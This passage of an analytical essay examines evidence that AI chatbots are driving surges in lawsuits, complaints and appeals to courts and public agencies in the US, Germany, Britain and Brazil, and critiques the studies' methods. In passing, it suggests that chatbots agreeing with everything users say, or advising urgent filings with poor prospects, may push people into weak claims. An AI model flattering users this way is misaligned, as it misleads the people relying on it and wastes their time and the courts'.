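Schmitz and colleagues say the data is consistent with widespread flooding and provides evidence that AI is increasing the volume and complexity of requests to at least some services. They do not claim that AI caused any of the surges, or say what share of services is affected.

The paper's numbers don't give a reliable estimate of that share, because the 2,288 services are ones a language model identified as possibly affected, which is far from a random sample. This makes the 4% from dividing 84 by 2,288 misleading. The paper doesn't rank countries, because governments differ in how openly they discuss such matters and the models may work better in some languages than others.

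Local Government Lawyer reports that Schmitz thinks the true number of affected services is probably higher. That seems likely, given how many surges the search could have missed. But according to the paper, the attribution rule may also have wrongly included some of the 84.

Schmitz and colleagues propose analysing volumes over time, surveying citizens about their use of AI and studying usage data where it is available to get firmer answers. Where submissions are public, as many court filings are, researchers can also check the text for signs of AI instead of relying on an official's impression.

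## Signs of AI use in court filings and complaints

American federal courts keep much better records of self-representation than most public bodies. They note whether each side in a civil case has a lawyer, and many complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) are public. Researchers can therefore track the number of people suing without a lawyer over two decades and check their complaints for signs of AI.

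Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, did both. They analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases going back to fiscal year 2005, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation over things like product recalls. For most of that time about 11% of cases had a self-represented litigant ("pro se" in the United States). Then the share began to climb:

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
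| --- | --- | --- |
| Average, 2005–2022 | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The 2025 figure is almost 80% above the old average. Cases with lawyers were also about 7% above their old average, so self-represented litigants account for 59% of the total growth. The rise happened even though filing a federal case costs $405 unless the court waives the fee, a charge of the kind Wolf wants Hesse to consider.

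Nearly all the new self-represented litigants are plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff about doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167 a year, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. A chatbot could most easily change a person's decision about whether to sue, which is a choice defendants don't have.

Some of the new plaintiffs might have hired a lawyer in the past. Those people add nothing to the number of cases, though they may make a case harder to handle. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted about 2,270 more self-represented plaintiffs per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before it, and about 1,020 fewer cases with lawyers. Even if every missing case came from someone who had dropped a lawyer, that would explain less than half of the increase. (There could be more switching than this if lawyers' filings would otherwise have grown.)

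### No jump, but a steeper slope

Cohen-Sasson also tested the timing with an interrupted time series analysis of about 2.8 million filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025. This method fits a trend line to the years before an event, extends it forward, and estimates whether later figures jump away from the line at the time of the event and whether they start to climb at a different rate.

Before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff was almost flat, rising by 0.08 percentage points a year. The estimated jump at the release is 1.1 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.17). But the share then rose faster, by an extra 0.73 points per quarter, and by late 2025 it was about eight points above the old trend. Controlling for the pandemic hardly changes this.

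One would expect a gradual climb from a technology that people take up over several years, but other things, such as household debt, also build up gradually. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group of courts without it to compare with, and the model's estimate of its effect includes the effects of whatever else changed after 2022. The model can show that the earlier trend changed, but not why. Shah and Levy's design has the same weakness, and they say they have not identified a causal effect, only a pattern that is hard to explain without AI.

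Part of the rise also reflects a change in the mix of cases. Cohen-Sasson's raw figures imply that the odds of a plaintiff having no lawyer were about 1.6 times as high after the release as before. Adjusting for court district and type of case lowers the ratio to 1.36. AI could have helped change the mix, for instance by making civil rights suits easier to bring, so the adjusted figure may understate AI's effect.

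### Which cases rose

Shah and Levy ranked 86 types of case by how often people represented themselves before ChatGPT, then split the list at the midpoint. The "simple" half includes civil rights (51% self-represented) and foreclosure (31%), and the "complex" half includes product liability (4%) and patents (3%). Self-representation rose sharply in the simple half and barely changed in the complex half. This pattern fits AI use well, because a civil rights complaint is largely a written account of what happened, while a patent case requires expert witnesses and long exchanges of evidence.

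I think this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same gap would appear if self-representation had grown at the same rate everywhere. With growth of 50%, a type of case that started at 40% self-represented gains 20 points, and one that started at 4% gains only two. Shah and Levy's own model has a similar problem. In the model, people go without a lawyer when the price is more than the lawyer is worth to them. AI lowers that value, but an equal rise in lawyers' prices would change the self-represented share in exactly the same way.

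Cohen-Sasson gives a finer breakdown by case type. Self-representation among plaintiffs rose from 28.2% to 35.6% in civil rights cases and from 11.2% to 19.5% in a broad group called "other statutory". It barely changed in labour and intellectual property cases, and fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and 3.7 in immigration cases.

The Social Security result fits poorly with GovAI's account, since these cases include challenges to refused benefits, much like the German claimant's. One possible reason is that claimants in these challenges ask a judge to find a legal error in an existing record, so a chatbot's fluent account of the facts is less useful. The share could also have fallen because lawyers filed more.

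Immigration provides the most direct example of AI helping to produce lawsuits. In Vermont, self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from people asking the court to order the immigration agency to decide a delayed application. Guides circulated online, and one on Reddit told readers to draft the papers with Microsoft Copilot and pay a freelance lawyer $150 to polish them. AI was only part of the cause. Some applicants had been waiting two years or more, and the guides steered them to a small court with a reputation for speed.

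Vermont adds less than half a percentage point to the national share. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 also exceeded the highest figure for any year before 2023, so the policies of a single state or court can't explain the rise.

### Hard times as a rival explanation

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) objects that Shah and Levy overlook that people usually go to court without a lawyer because they can't afford one. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more low-income borrowers were falling behind. Poorer people also tend to have the "simple" cases. Georgetown Law adds that the rise in self-represented filings started in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that these filings had already grown by 42% between 2008 and 2012, around the last deep recession.

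These are fair points, but several of them fit the details badly:

- People who fall behind on debts get sued, as Georgetown Law says. That should produce more self-represented defendants, and their number fell.
- The early rise looks like a recovery from the pandemic. In the case-level database that Shah and Levy use alongside the annual totals, the self-represented share was 14.1% in 2019, 12.5% in 2021 and 14.1% again in 2022. It then rose to 19.9% by 2025.
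- A 42% rise is about half the size of the recent one. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes the same argument in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* with a much smaller figure, nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013.
- Cohen-Sasson found that the proportion of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If poverty were driving the surge, one would expect it to rise. (This isn't conclusive, because many people can find $405 but not the price of a lawyer.)

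Georgetown Law's political explanation is harder to dismiss. The largest yearly increase, about 10,000 cases, came in fiscal year 2025, when the new administration was freezing civil rights litigation and dropping enforcement against financial companies. Some people probably sued because the government no longer would. But the share had already risen by three percentage points in fiscal year 2024, which ended before the election.

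Shah's closest thing to a reply is a comment to Law360 Pulse that the results really fit only a general-purpose technology and coincide with the arrival of powerful AI models. Tashea answers that nobody has shown that AI brings cases to court that would otherwise have stayed out. He is right, but AI still seems likely to be a large part of the explanation, since no other explanation accounts for the timing, the geographic spread and the rise among plaintiffs all at once. These records can't show how large that part is.

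### Looking for AI in the text

Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the 2026 share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

Georgetown Law mistakenly describes these as filings by self-represented litigants. The sample includes lawyers' complaints, and probably overrepresents them, because the archive depends on uploads from users of a browser extension, who are disproportionately attorneys, journalists and researchers. The check therefore shows that AI-written text is reaching the courts, but not who is sending it.

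Georgetown Law also distrusts the detector, partly because the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for it did not include legal text. The 800 older complaints largely answer the worry about false alarms, since they are legal text and humans almost certainly wrote them. But if more non-native English speakers now sue without a lawyer, false alarms could have become more common since 2022, and a test on older complaints wouldn't reveal it. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports that seven widely used detectors wrongly classified more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, though Pangram may do better.

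Missed cases are probably a bigger problem. When Liang asked ChatGPT to rewrite its own college admission essays in literary language, the highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%. A litigant who edits a chatbot's draft, or who only asks it which law applies, may leave no trace of AI use.

Cohen-Sasson's measure covers only self-represented plaintiffs. It scores 12,842 complaints in civil rights and "other statutory" cases from fiscal years 2018 to 2025 on three features common in chatbot prose: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It flags a complaint if its average rank on the three is above the 75th percentile.

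Some people write like this without help, so Cohen-Sasson applied the same cut-off to complaints from before ChatGPT and subtracted the share that passed it. This left 13.9% of the later complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely, and 4.3% of those on the courts' standard forms, which have less room for chatbot prose. A looser cut-off raises the 13.9% to 15.4%, and a stricter one lowers it to 10.3%. The three features also appear together in 8.3% of freely written complaints, up from 2.1% before ChatGPT, which suggests a common source.

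The subtraction assumes that unaided writing has stayed the same. If the newcomers are more practised writers than earlier plaintiffs, it would count some of them as AI users. The close match Cohen-Sasson notes between the flagged share and ChatGPT's user numbers adds little evidence, because both were rising and almost any two rising series would match over 11 quarters.

Neither text check shows whether AI caused a lawsuit. A plaintiff whose complaint is flagged might have sued anyway, and the checks miss people who sued because a chatbot persuaded them to but wrote the complaint alone.

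### More activity in each case

A docket lists what happens in a court case, with an entry for each motion, response, order or hearing. Shah and Levy matched 46 million entries to their cases and counted those from each case's first 180 days, so that they could compare recent cases with older ones. They had complete data for 54 of the 94 federal districts, and those 54 handle about 80% of self-represented cases.

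By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court than before ChatGPT. Entries per case had risen by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that cases per court had risen by about 87%. As in the hypothetical office, quantitative and qualitative growth multiply. Entry counts are only a rough guide to a judge's workload, because an entry can be a one-line notice or a 100-page motion.

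Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are using AI as well, which is plausible, but a change in how courts record events would have a similar effect. After allowing for that rise, entries per self-represented case grew by only about 12%. But almost all the growth in self-represented cases was in "simple" types, where entries per case rose from 16.4 to 24.3, compared with 19.0 to 19.2 in "complex" ones. A change in record-keeping would probably have affected both.

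The courts still finish about the same proportion of self-represented cases within 180 days as they did before the pandemic, though the number they finish in that time has risen from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000. These figures show much more activity but no growing delay, so they don't establish whether the courts are strained enough for the increase to count as flooding. Judges may be working harder, giving each case less attention or finding the extra entries easy to deal with.

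### Why flagged complaints fail more often

Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end. Among cases that finished within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% since. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Plaintiffs and defendants without lawyers still win less than 1% of the time. Because there are many more cases, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, which is evidence against the idea that the newcomers' claims are mostly worthless.

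Cohen-Sasson's comparison is less encouraging. Among freely written complaints from after ChatGPT's release, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with the AI flag and 53.6% of those without it. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8% against 39.0%). The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4. There were too few judgments to compare win rates usefully. The percentages imply three wins out of 47 in the flagged group and 28 out of 333 in the other.

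The two studies are compatible. If about 14% of complaints contain visible AI writing and judges dismiss those 7.5 points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point.

Chatbots may write bad complaints. Federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, and Cohen-Sasson suggests that language models are better at supplying citations than at turning one person's circumstances into a story. But the plaintiffs in the two groups also differ. In the flagged group, 79% had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others, so the flagged plaintiffs may have had less experience of court. Easier drafting, or a chatbot that agrees with everything its user says, may also have encouraged some of them to bring weak claims.

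Whether a plaintiff is flagged also depends on how they used AI. A plaintiff who pastes in a chatbot's answer unchanged is likely to be flagged, while one who checks the citations and rewrites the draft may not be. The comparison is therefore partly between careless AI users and a group that includes both careful AI users and people who used no AI.

Cohen-Sasson's comparison also has a timing problem. It includes only cases that have ended, and flagged complaints tend to be newer because AI use was growing. Suppose half of all cases are dismissed after six months and the other half settle after 18. Cases filed two years ago would all have ended, half of them in dismissal. Of the cases filed one year ago, only the dismissed ones would have ended, so the dismissal rate would appear to be 100%. A group with more recent cases will therefore look worse even if its claims are just as good. Shah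 and Levy avoid this by following every case for the same 180 days. Cohen-Sasson warns that many recent cases are still pending, but nobody has worked out how much of the 7.5-point gap this explains.

Vera Scanlon, a chief magistrate judge in New York, has seen better complaints and better-informed responses from self-represented litigants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. She has also read a brief that seemed sensible until she found that the cases it cited did not exist.

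Law360 Pulse describes Nan Zhong, a software manager who approached about 80 lawyers and organisations before suing four universities with the help of AI. Zhong has partly defeated a motion to dismiss. It also quotes James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long complaints, apparently using AI, and had her whole case thrown out. Tyminski thinks she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

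### Complaints about banks and lenders

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, collects complaints about financial companies and passes them on to those companies. The company, not a judge, decides whether to offer relief such as a refund. According to *NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints* (2023), specialists at the company make these decisions, relief costs the company money, and a high rate of relief can damage its reputation.

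Visible AI use arrived here much earlier than in the courts. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, studied 687,241 complaints from January 2022 to August 2024. Their method doesn't label individual complaints. It treats all the text from a period as a mixture

(1 − *α*) × *P* + *α* × *Q*

where *P* is the pattern of word use in human complaints, *Q* is the pattern in AI-written ones, and *α* is the share of text that AI wrote or substantially changed. The method then finds the *α* that fits best. Before ChatGPT it gave a false reading of 1.5%. The estimate reached 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later.

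These figures are out of date, and Liang's 2026 dissertation doesn't update them because it covers the same period. Liang and colleagues thought the levelling-off in 2024 might mean that most people willing to use AI had already started, or that text from newer models was harder to detect. The share of federal court complaints that were flagged rose about fivefold between 2024 and early 2026, so I would be surprised if the CFPB figure had stayed near 18%.

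The estimate puts a rough limit on how much AI could have increased the number of complaints by August 2024. If AI wrote 17.7% of complaints and none of those people would otherwise have complained, the other 82.3% would still have arrived, so AI would have raised the total by about 22%. Any increase beyond that would need another cause, such as rising debt or companies that file for clients in bulk, unless the method missed a lot of AI use. The true effect was probably well below the limit, because many users must have had a complaint in mind before they opened a chatbot.

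AI use was somewhat higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%, compared with 17.4% elsewhere), which fits the hope that chatbots help people who find official writing difficult. But AI use was lower outside the most urban areas (10.9%, compared with 18.2% within them). Both results compare places, not the people who complained.

These complaints may also work better. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, by Shin, Kim and Shin, found that companies are more likely to offer relief when a complaint was written with AI help, according to a summary in Wang, Zhu and Chen's *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026). (The summary calls the researchers "Sang and Bae", but the paper's reference list has the right names.) The research combines observational data with experiments, which matter because observational data alone would have the same problem as Cohen-Sasson's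 dismissal rates. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), which analyses 113,424 CFPB complaints, warns that people who write certain kinds of complaint may also be better or worse at helping to resolve them.

Other factors clearly matter more than style. In Wang and colleagues' data on 176,942 complaints about bank accounts, about 15% ended with a payment to the customer, and the best predictor of the response was which company received the complaint. Bank of America typically paid in 30% to 50% of cases and Capital One in fewer than 15%. Payments have become less common at most banks since 2018. That decline began well before ChatGPT and is weak evidence of whether AI helps an individual customer, but any advantage from AI has not been large enough to reverse it.

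The bank and court results may differ because of who decides. A bank can refund a fee because arguing would cost more, or because a well-written letter suggests the customer won't give up. A federal judge has to decide whether the facts support a legal claim, which better writing doesn't change. In the submission model, AI seems to lower *C* for both bank customers and litigants, but so far there is evidence that it raises *p* only for the bank customers. Public bodies that can settle a complaint with a goodwill payment are closer to the bank's position, and paying out on well-written complaints may encourage more of them.

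## What agencies and tribunals report

In one of the paper's most prominent examples, Schmitz and colleagues write that some German social courts largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The courts' own statistics show smaller increases in total filings: 13% in Duisburg, almost 20% in Hesse and, according to the Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026), 15% in Gelsenkirchen.

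National figures come from a survey by a judges' journal, which the news agency dpa reported in *Deutlich mehr Verfahren bei Sozialgerichten* (2026). Ordinary claims rose by 10% to more than 263,500, and urgent applications rose by 47% to almost 40,000. Together that is an increase of about 14%. The 55% is probably a figure for urgent applications at particular courts, which did grow at about that rate:

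| Courts | Period | Ordinary claims | Urgent applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of Germany | 2025 | +10% | +47% |
| Duisburg | 2025 | +10% | +53% |
| Gelsenkirchen | 2025 | +13% | +42% |
| Baden-Württemberg | 2025 | +17% | +70% |
| Berlin | 2025 | +11% | +37% |
| Lower Saxony | First half of 2026 | +21% | +106% |

The figures for Lower Saxony are from Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026). A separate 55% figure, from Sonntagsblatt's *Landessozialgerichts-Präsidentin kritisiert Klageflut aufgrund von KI* (2026), is the rise in Bavarian cases about basic income support in the third quarter of 2026, when all filings there rose by 27%.

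GovAI's paper also mentions letters of more than 4,000 pages. *Bürgergeld-Klagewelle durch KI* (2026) reports that Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, Germany's highest court for these disputes, told reporters about an application with 4,500 pages of reasons. She presented it as an extreme case. Bindra, in *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe*, describes pleadings of more than 100 pages when a few would do. These are probably a better guide to what a judge might face.

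### The attraction of an urgent application

An ordinary claim in Duisburg takes nearly 14 months on average, and an urgent application takes less than two. A judge has to be almost certain of an entitlement to uphold an ordinary claim, but in an urgent case the entitlement only has to be more likely than not. The applicant in an urgent case must also show that the matter can't wait.

Neither route has a court fee, and a claimant who loses doesn't pay the authority's costs. The judge has to investigate the facts whatever the claimant writes, so a claimant with a good case can still win with a badly written brief. When a chatbot can do the writing, claimants have little reason not to ask for a quick ruling.

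Julia Pfeffer, a social court judge in Hesse, says that AI often seems to advise people to file urgent applications even when their prospects are poor (WNOZ, *KI erleichtert Rechtsweg und erhöht Zahl der Sozialklagen*). This would explain why urgent applications have grown so much faster than ordinary claims.

### How good the evidence for AI is

Litigants rarely label AI-written text, so the Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen relies on its judges' experience to estimate how much litigants use AI. The judges believe AI helped write a considerable share of the filings about basic income support, especially those from people without lawyers, but plays only a minor role in pension cases. They rate its overall use as moderate but clearly growing.

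Court leaders disagree about how much of the increase AI has caused. Lioba Huss, vice-president of the higher social court for Lower Saxony and Bremen, thinks AI is the main cause there. In Bavaria, Sonntagsblatt's *Bayerns Sozialgerichte melden starken Anstieg bei Klagen und Eilanträgen* reports that the higher court's president, Edith Mente, suspected a mixture of an ageing population, economic insecurity and forthcoming laws. She added that people often use AI to write their claims.

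Several details in the statistics support a substantial role for AI:

- Filings rose most where judges see most AI. In Hesse, cases about basic income support rose by 42% in 2025, pension cases by 9% and accident insurance cases not at all.
- Legal aid spending in Gelsenkirchen was almost unchanged, at about €750,000, although filings rose by 15%. Legal aid pays for lawyers, so the extra cases probably came mostly from people without one. (Payments can lag behind filings, which makes this less certain.)
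- The increase was abrupt. In Hesse, filings in the first quarter of 2025 were only about 1% above those of a year earlier. They were 19% up in the second quarter, 34% up in the fourth and 46% up in the first quarter of 2026.

The court in Duisburg has perhaps the most suggestive figures. Ordinary claims about basic income support rose by 1% in 2025, from 2,530 to 2,555, while urgent applications about the same benefit rose by 45%, from 503 to 728. If jobcentres had just been refusing more people, both numbers should have risen substantially. But in Gelsenkirchen, less than an hour away, ordinary claims about basic income support, social assistance and asylum seekers' benefits rose by 35% and urgent ones by 40%. Either AI use affected the two courts differently or something local also affected the numbers.

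Some of the surge has local causes. The Sozialgericht Duisburg mentions that a regional authority changed its practice on paying for assistants for disabled children at nursery, and that most of the resulting disputes were urgent applications. But this can't explain most of the surge. The court received 375 more urgent applications than the year before, and 225 of the additional ones concerned basic income support, which is a different area of law.

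National welfare reform is a weaker explanation for the 2025 rise than for any later one, because the new rules on basic income support took effect on 1 July 2026, more than a year after filings in Hesse began to climb. Economic hardship is harder to rule out, because it would affect the same benefits and people who can't pay their rent have good reason to want a quick ruling. Dividing the number of urgent applications by the number of refusals and benefit cuts would be a useful check, but neither the Hessian report nor the one from Gelsenkirchen does this.

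The shortage of lawyers also matters, though mainly as a reason for people to turn to chatbots. A parliamentary question printed by the Bundestag (2026) lists 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law and 11,314 in employment law. In taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026), Fuchsloch described a claimant who had asked 25 lawyers to take his case and found none who would. But specialists have been leaving the field for years, and filings fell for most of that time.

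### A surge from a low starting point

The German courts have handled more cases in earlier years than they did in 2025. Hesse's social courts received 20,330 cases in 2025, compared with 27,879 in 2018, when disputes about health insurance more than doubled. Gelsenkirchen received 671 urgent applications in 2025, compared with 814 in 2017. In Saxony-Anhalt, the Landessozialgericht Sachsen-Anhalt's *Jahresstatistik LSG LSA 2025* gives 8,504 new cases for 2025, which is about 5% more than in 2024 but only about a third of the 26,064 in 2010.

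These earlier peaks came long before chatbots. In Rhineland-Palatinate, filings rose by about a fifth in 2025 but stayed well below the 2018 level, and *Deutlich mehr Klagen vor Sozialgerichten in RLP* (2026) notes that the numbers depend heavily on changes in the law. A large rise is therefore not unusual for these courts, so evidence that AI contributed has to come from which types of cases increased and how people wrote their filings.

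The low starting point also meant the courts handled the 2025 increase fairly well. Hesse had the same 82 judicial posts as in 2024 and finished almost 8% more cases. Its backlog grew by only 2%, to 26,254, still lower than at the end of any year from 2016 to 2023. The average ordinary claim in Duisburg took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. Even the Federal Social Court, whose president gave the strongest warning, reduced its backlog from 980 cases to 796.

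Average durations can hide a problem, though, because they cover only finished cases. Judges have to deal with urgent applications first, so ordinary claims may sit untouched without affecting the average until somebody finishes them. In Duisburg the number of finished urgent cases rose by 31% in 2025, and the number of finished ordinary claims fell by 11%. (The court also had about 6% less judicial staff time, so urgent work is only part of the reason.)

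Urgent applications delay ordinary claims, and Mente fears that the prospect of longer waits will lead more people to ask for urgent rulings, which would lengthen the delays further. By the third quarter of 2026, urgent applications in Bavaria had more than doubled in a year. If that growth continues, the courts will soon use up their spare capacity from the quiet years.

Germany provides the strongest evidence among the five cases. Its courts publish counts by type of case, judges read the submissions, and filings rose most in the areas where those judges see the most AI use. Each of the other four cases lacks at least one of these strengths. AI's share of the increase can't be calculated from the German evidence, but the pattern is hard to explain without AI.

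### Tenants' complaints in England

The Housing Ombudsman investigates complaints about social landlords in England, such as councils and housing associations. Tenants pay nothing, but normally have to go through the landlord's own complaints procedure first. The reported number of complaints rose from about 2,600 in 2022 to more than 7,000 in 2025.

A chatbot could tell a tenant with a mouldy bedroom that the ombudsman exists and then write the complaint. mySociety reports that the journalist Martin Rosenbaum found complaints rising across British public complaints bodies, and that people in several sectors worry about AI's contribution. A rise across many bodies suggests that housing policy isn't the only cause. But worse services or a greater willingness to complain would also affect many bodies at once, so the rise doesn't show that AI accounts for the rest.

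Housing complaints have unusually strong explanations other than AI. Until October 2022, tenants who had finished the landlord's procedure had to wait eight weeks or go through an intermediary such as an MP before the ombudsman could take their complaint. Parliament abolished that step two months before the release of ChatGPT. In November 2022 an inquest found that mould in a housing association flat had killed a two-year-old boy, Awaab Ishak, and the outcry led to new legislation and a government campaign telling tenants how to complain. With annual figures, it is practically impossible to separate these effects from that of ChatGPT, which was released in the same quarter.

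An ombudsman can count people who get in touch, complaints accepted for investigation or complaints decided. If the 7,000 are decisions, the increase partly reflects how many investigators the ombudsman has hired, so it might be a sign of greater capacity. The number of people still waiting would then be the measure of strain.

### British benefit appeals

Tom Loosemore writes in Computer Weekly that British benefit appeals have risen by more than 60% since 2022, when he says the first AI tools for benefits appeared. He gives no underlying counts, so a reader can't tell which appeals the figure covers.

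A claimant who disagrees with a decision normally has to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider it, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. Loosemore writes of appeals "to" the department, which could mean either stage. The two stages make different demands on the state, because an official can review a file alone, while a tribunal may have to hold a hearing.

The argument that AI increased appeals rests entirely on timing, and 2022 is a poor year to start from. The department suspended face-to-face disability assessments in March 2020 and brought them back gradually, which delayed many of the decisions that people might have appealed. Claims for disability benefits have also grown strongly since the pandemic. If the department made 40% more decisions and the share of claimants who appealed rose from 10% to 11.4%, appeals would go up by 60%, but most of the increase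 would come from the extra decisions. Appeals per decision would be a much better test.

Loosemore says only that the increase "might be attributed" to AI. He doesn't discuss waiting times or backlogs, so his example doesn't show whether the appeals have strained anyone.

### Medical certificates in Brazil

Brazil's social security institute, the INSS, pays a temporary benefit to insured workers who are too ill to work. In many cases, applicants can upload a doctor's certificate and receive a decision without seeing a government doctor. This spares sick people a journey and a long wait, but it makes the decision depend heavily on one document.

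Schmitz and colleagues list this as a case in which people tried to get the benefit with AI-generated certificates. The government responded with AI tools to detect fakes better. The researchers classify the case as purely qualitative, so they don't claim that the number of applications rose. The label is a slightly odd fit, because a forged certificate need not be longer or more complicated than a real one. Forgeries make work because officials can no longer take real certificates at face value.

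People forged medical certificates long before language models existed, and the option to apply without an examination would have made forgery more worthwhile even without AI. Counts of detected fakes wouldn't show how much forgery AI has added. If a new detection tool finds twice as many, there may be twice as many fakes, or the old checks may have missed half of them. Inspectors could learn more by checking random samples of certificates from before and after chatbots became common with the doctors named on them.

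### Challenges to American voters

In many American states, a voter can challenge another person's registration, for example by claiming that the person has moved away. Local election officials must then investigate, and the person may have to prove that they are still eligible. Activists can submit thousands of challenges at a time. Schmitz and colleagues classify voter roll challenges as both quantitative and qualitative flooding, and give them as an example of an organised adversarial campaign.

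Mass challenges to voter registrations began before ChatGPT. In December 2020 the activist group True the Vote announced challenges to about 364,000 registrations in Georgia, and a 2021 state law confirmed that one person may challenge any number of voters. A program can produce such challenges without a language model, by comparing the electoral roll with records of address changes and filling in a form for each mismatch. Such a program wouldn't count as an AI agent even under GovAI's broad definition. To show that AI caused a wave of challenges, one would have to know which software the activists used.

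Mass voter challenges can seriously affect election officials, whichever tool produced the list. Officials may have to examine thousands of names shortly before an election, when they have the least time. Unlike a benefit claim, a challenge also burdens someone who never contacted the office. These challenges are worrying for voters, but they are weak evidence of what language models have changed, because other tools can also produce the lists.

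### Entitled, weak and hostile requests

Schmitz and colleagues judge that most of their cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith, but they didn't measure how many of those people were entitled to what they asked for. Someone who honestly believes a chatbot's invented court ruling may still have no case. Loosemore's prediction that much of the new demand will be legitimate is also a judgement.

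German court outcomes come closest to a measurement, and they are mixed. Judges in Hesse ruled on 22% of the ordinary claims that ended in 2025. The claimant won completely in 10% of those rulings and partly in another 6%. But most of the other claims ended in a settlement, a concession by the authority or a withdrawal, so the share of people who got something may be higher. In Duisburg, about a third of ordinary claims succeeded at least in part, but only 17% of those about basic income support did.

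These rates mix AI users with everybody else. Fuchsloch says that some people who use AI win extra benefits or avert a cut, but that they are "clearly not the majority". For urgent cases, comparing rates over time is more informative. Claimants in Saxony won at least partly in 24.4% of urgent rulings in 2025, compared with 26.1% in 2024, according to annual figures published by Medienservice Sachsen. If urgent rulings there had grown by 47%, as urgent applications did nationally, and every additional claimant had lost, the rate would have dropped to about 18%. Saxony's increase may have been smaller, but the figures don't suggest a collapse in quality.

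A claimant with a weak case gets nothing from the state but can take up as much of a judge's time as an entitled one. In Duisburg, judges had to issue a formal order in 41% of the urgent cases they finished in 2025, up from 34% the year before. The other cases ended in ways that take less work, such as a withdrawal.

One weak claim can also lead to several more submissions. Fuchsloch describes claimants who lose, get angry with the court, ask the chatbot what to do next and send in another brief. Her court reports more complaints filed without the required lawyer, more objections that it failed to hear a party properly and a great many disciplinary complaints about judges.

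Fraud and sabotage both differ from weak claims in intent, but they do different kinds of damage. A person with a forged certificate wants to look like any other applicant, and costs the state most when nobody notices the forgery. A campaign against an election office can succeed even if officials reject every challenge. Holger Lange of VdK, a German welfare association, says people who use AI in the social courts are looking for guidance through a complicated system, not trying to paralyse the courts.

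Individual requests can be hard to sort. A Brazilian worker who is too ill to work but can't get a doctor's appointment might forge a certificate for a benefit he would qualify for with a real one. An American activist might sincerely believe that every name on her list is ineligible. An official would have to look beyond either document to discover this, which takes time whether or not AI produced the document.

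## How people use AI with government, and which services are most exposed

Companies that run chatbots can count conversations directly, while courts and agencies usually have to guess from a document's style whether its author used AI. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 14.65 million interactions with Google's Gemini models by topic. The interactions took place from 6 to 19 April 2026, mostly in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine. Schmitz and colleagues estimate that about 1% of them involved help with government.

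Government services and civic duties make up almost 20 times as large a share of Americans' non-work conversations as of their waking time outside work. But Americans spend very little time on them, only about 20 seconds a day on average if the 1% also holds for non-work conversations. The sample also included 15 April, the US tax filing deadline, which may have raised their share of conversations.

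About half of these conversations happen outside office hours, which Iscenko and colleagues compare to keeping government offices open around the clock. The other half happen during office hours, which cover only about 40 of a person's 112 waking hours a week, so people ask about government more often per hour while the offices are open.

Google has also published a breakdown of the topics, which Armstrong (2026), in *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*, uses to promote the product. Licences, fines, fees and taxes account for 40.1% of government and civic use, civic obligations and participation for 26%, finding and using government services for 16.5%, and social services for 15.4%. (Armstrong describes these as shares of people, but the chart gives shares of usage.)

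Much of this use can't add many submissions to government. For example, a driver who asks Gemini how to renew a licence will send in one renewal either way. Questions about social services, such as whether someone qualifies for disability benefits, are more likely to produce new claims, but they would be only about one in 650 of all requests. However, the 1% may leave out people drafting lawsuits, because Google's classification has a separate category for legal services.

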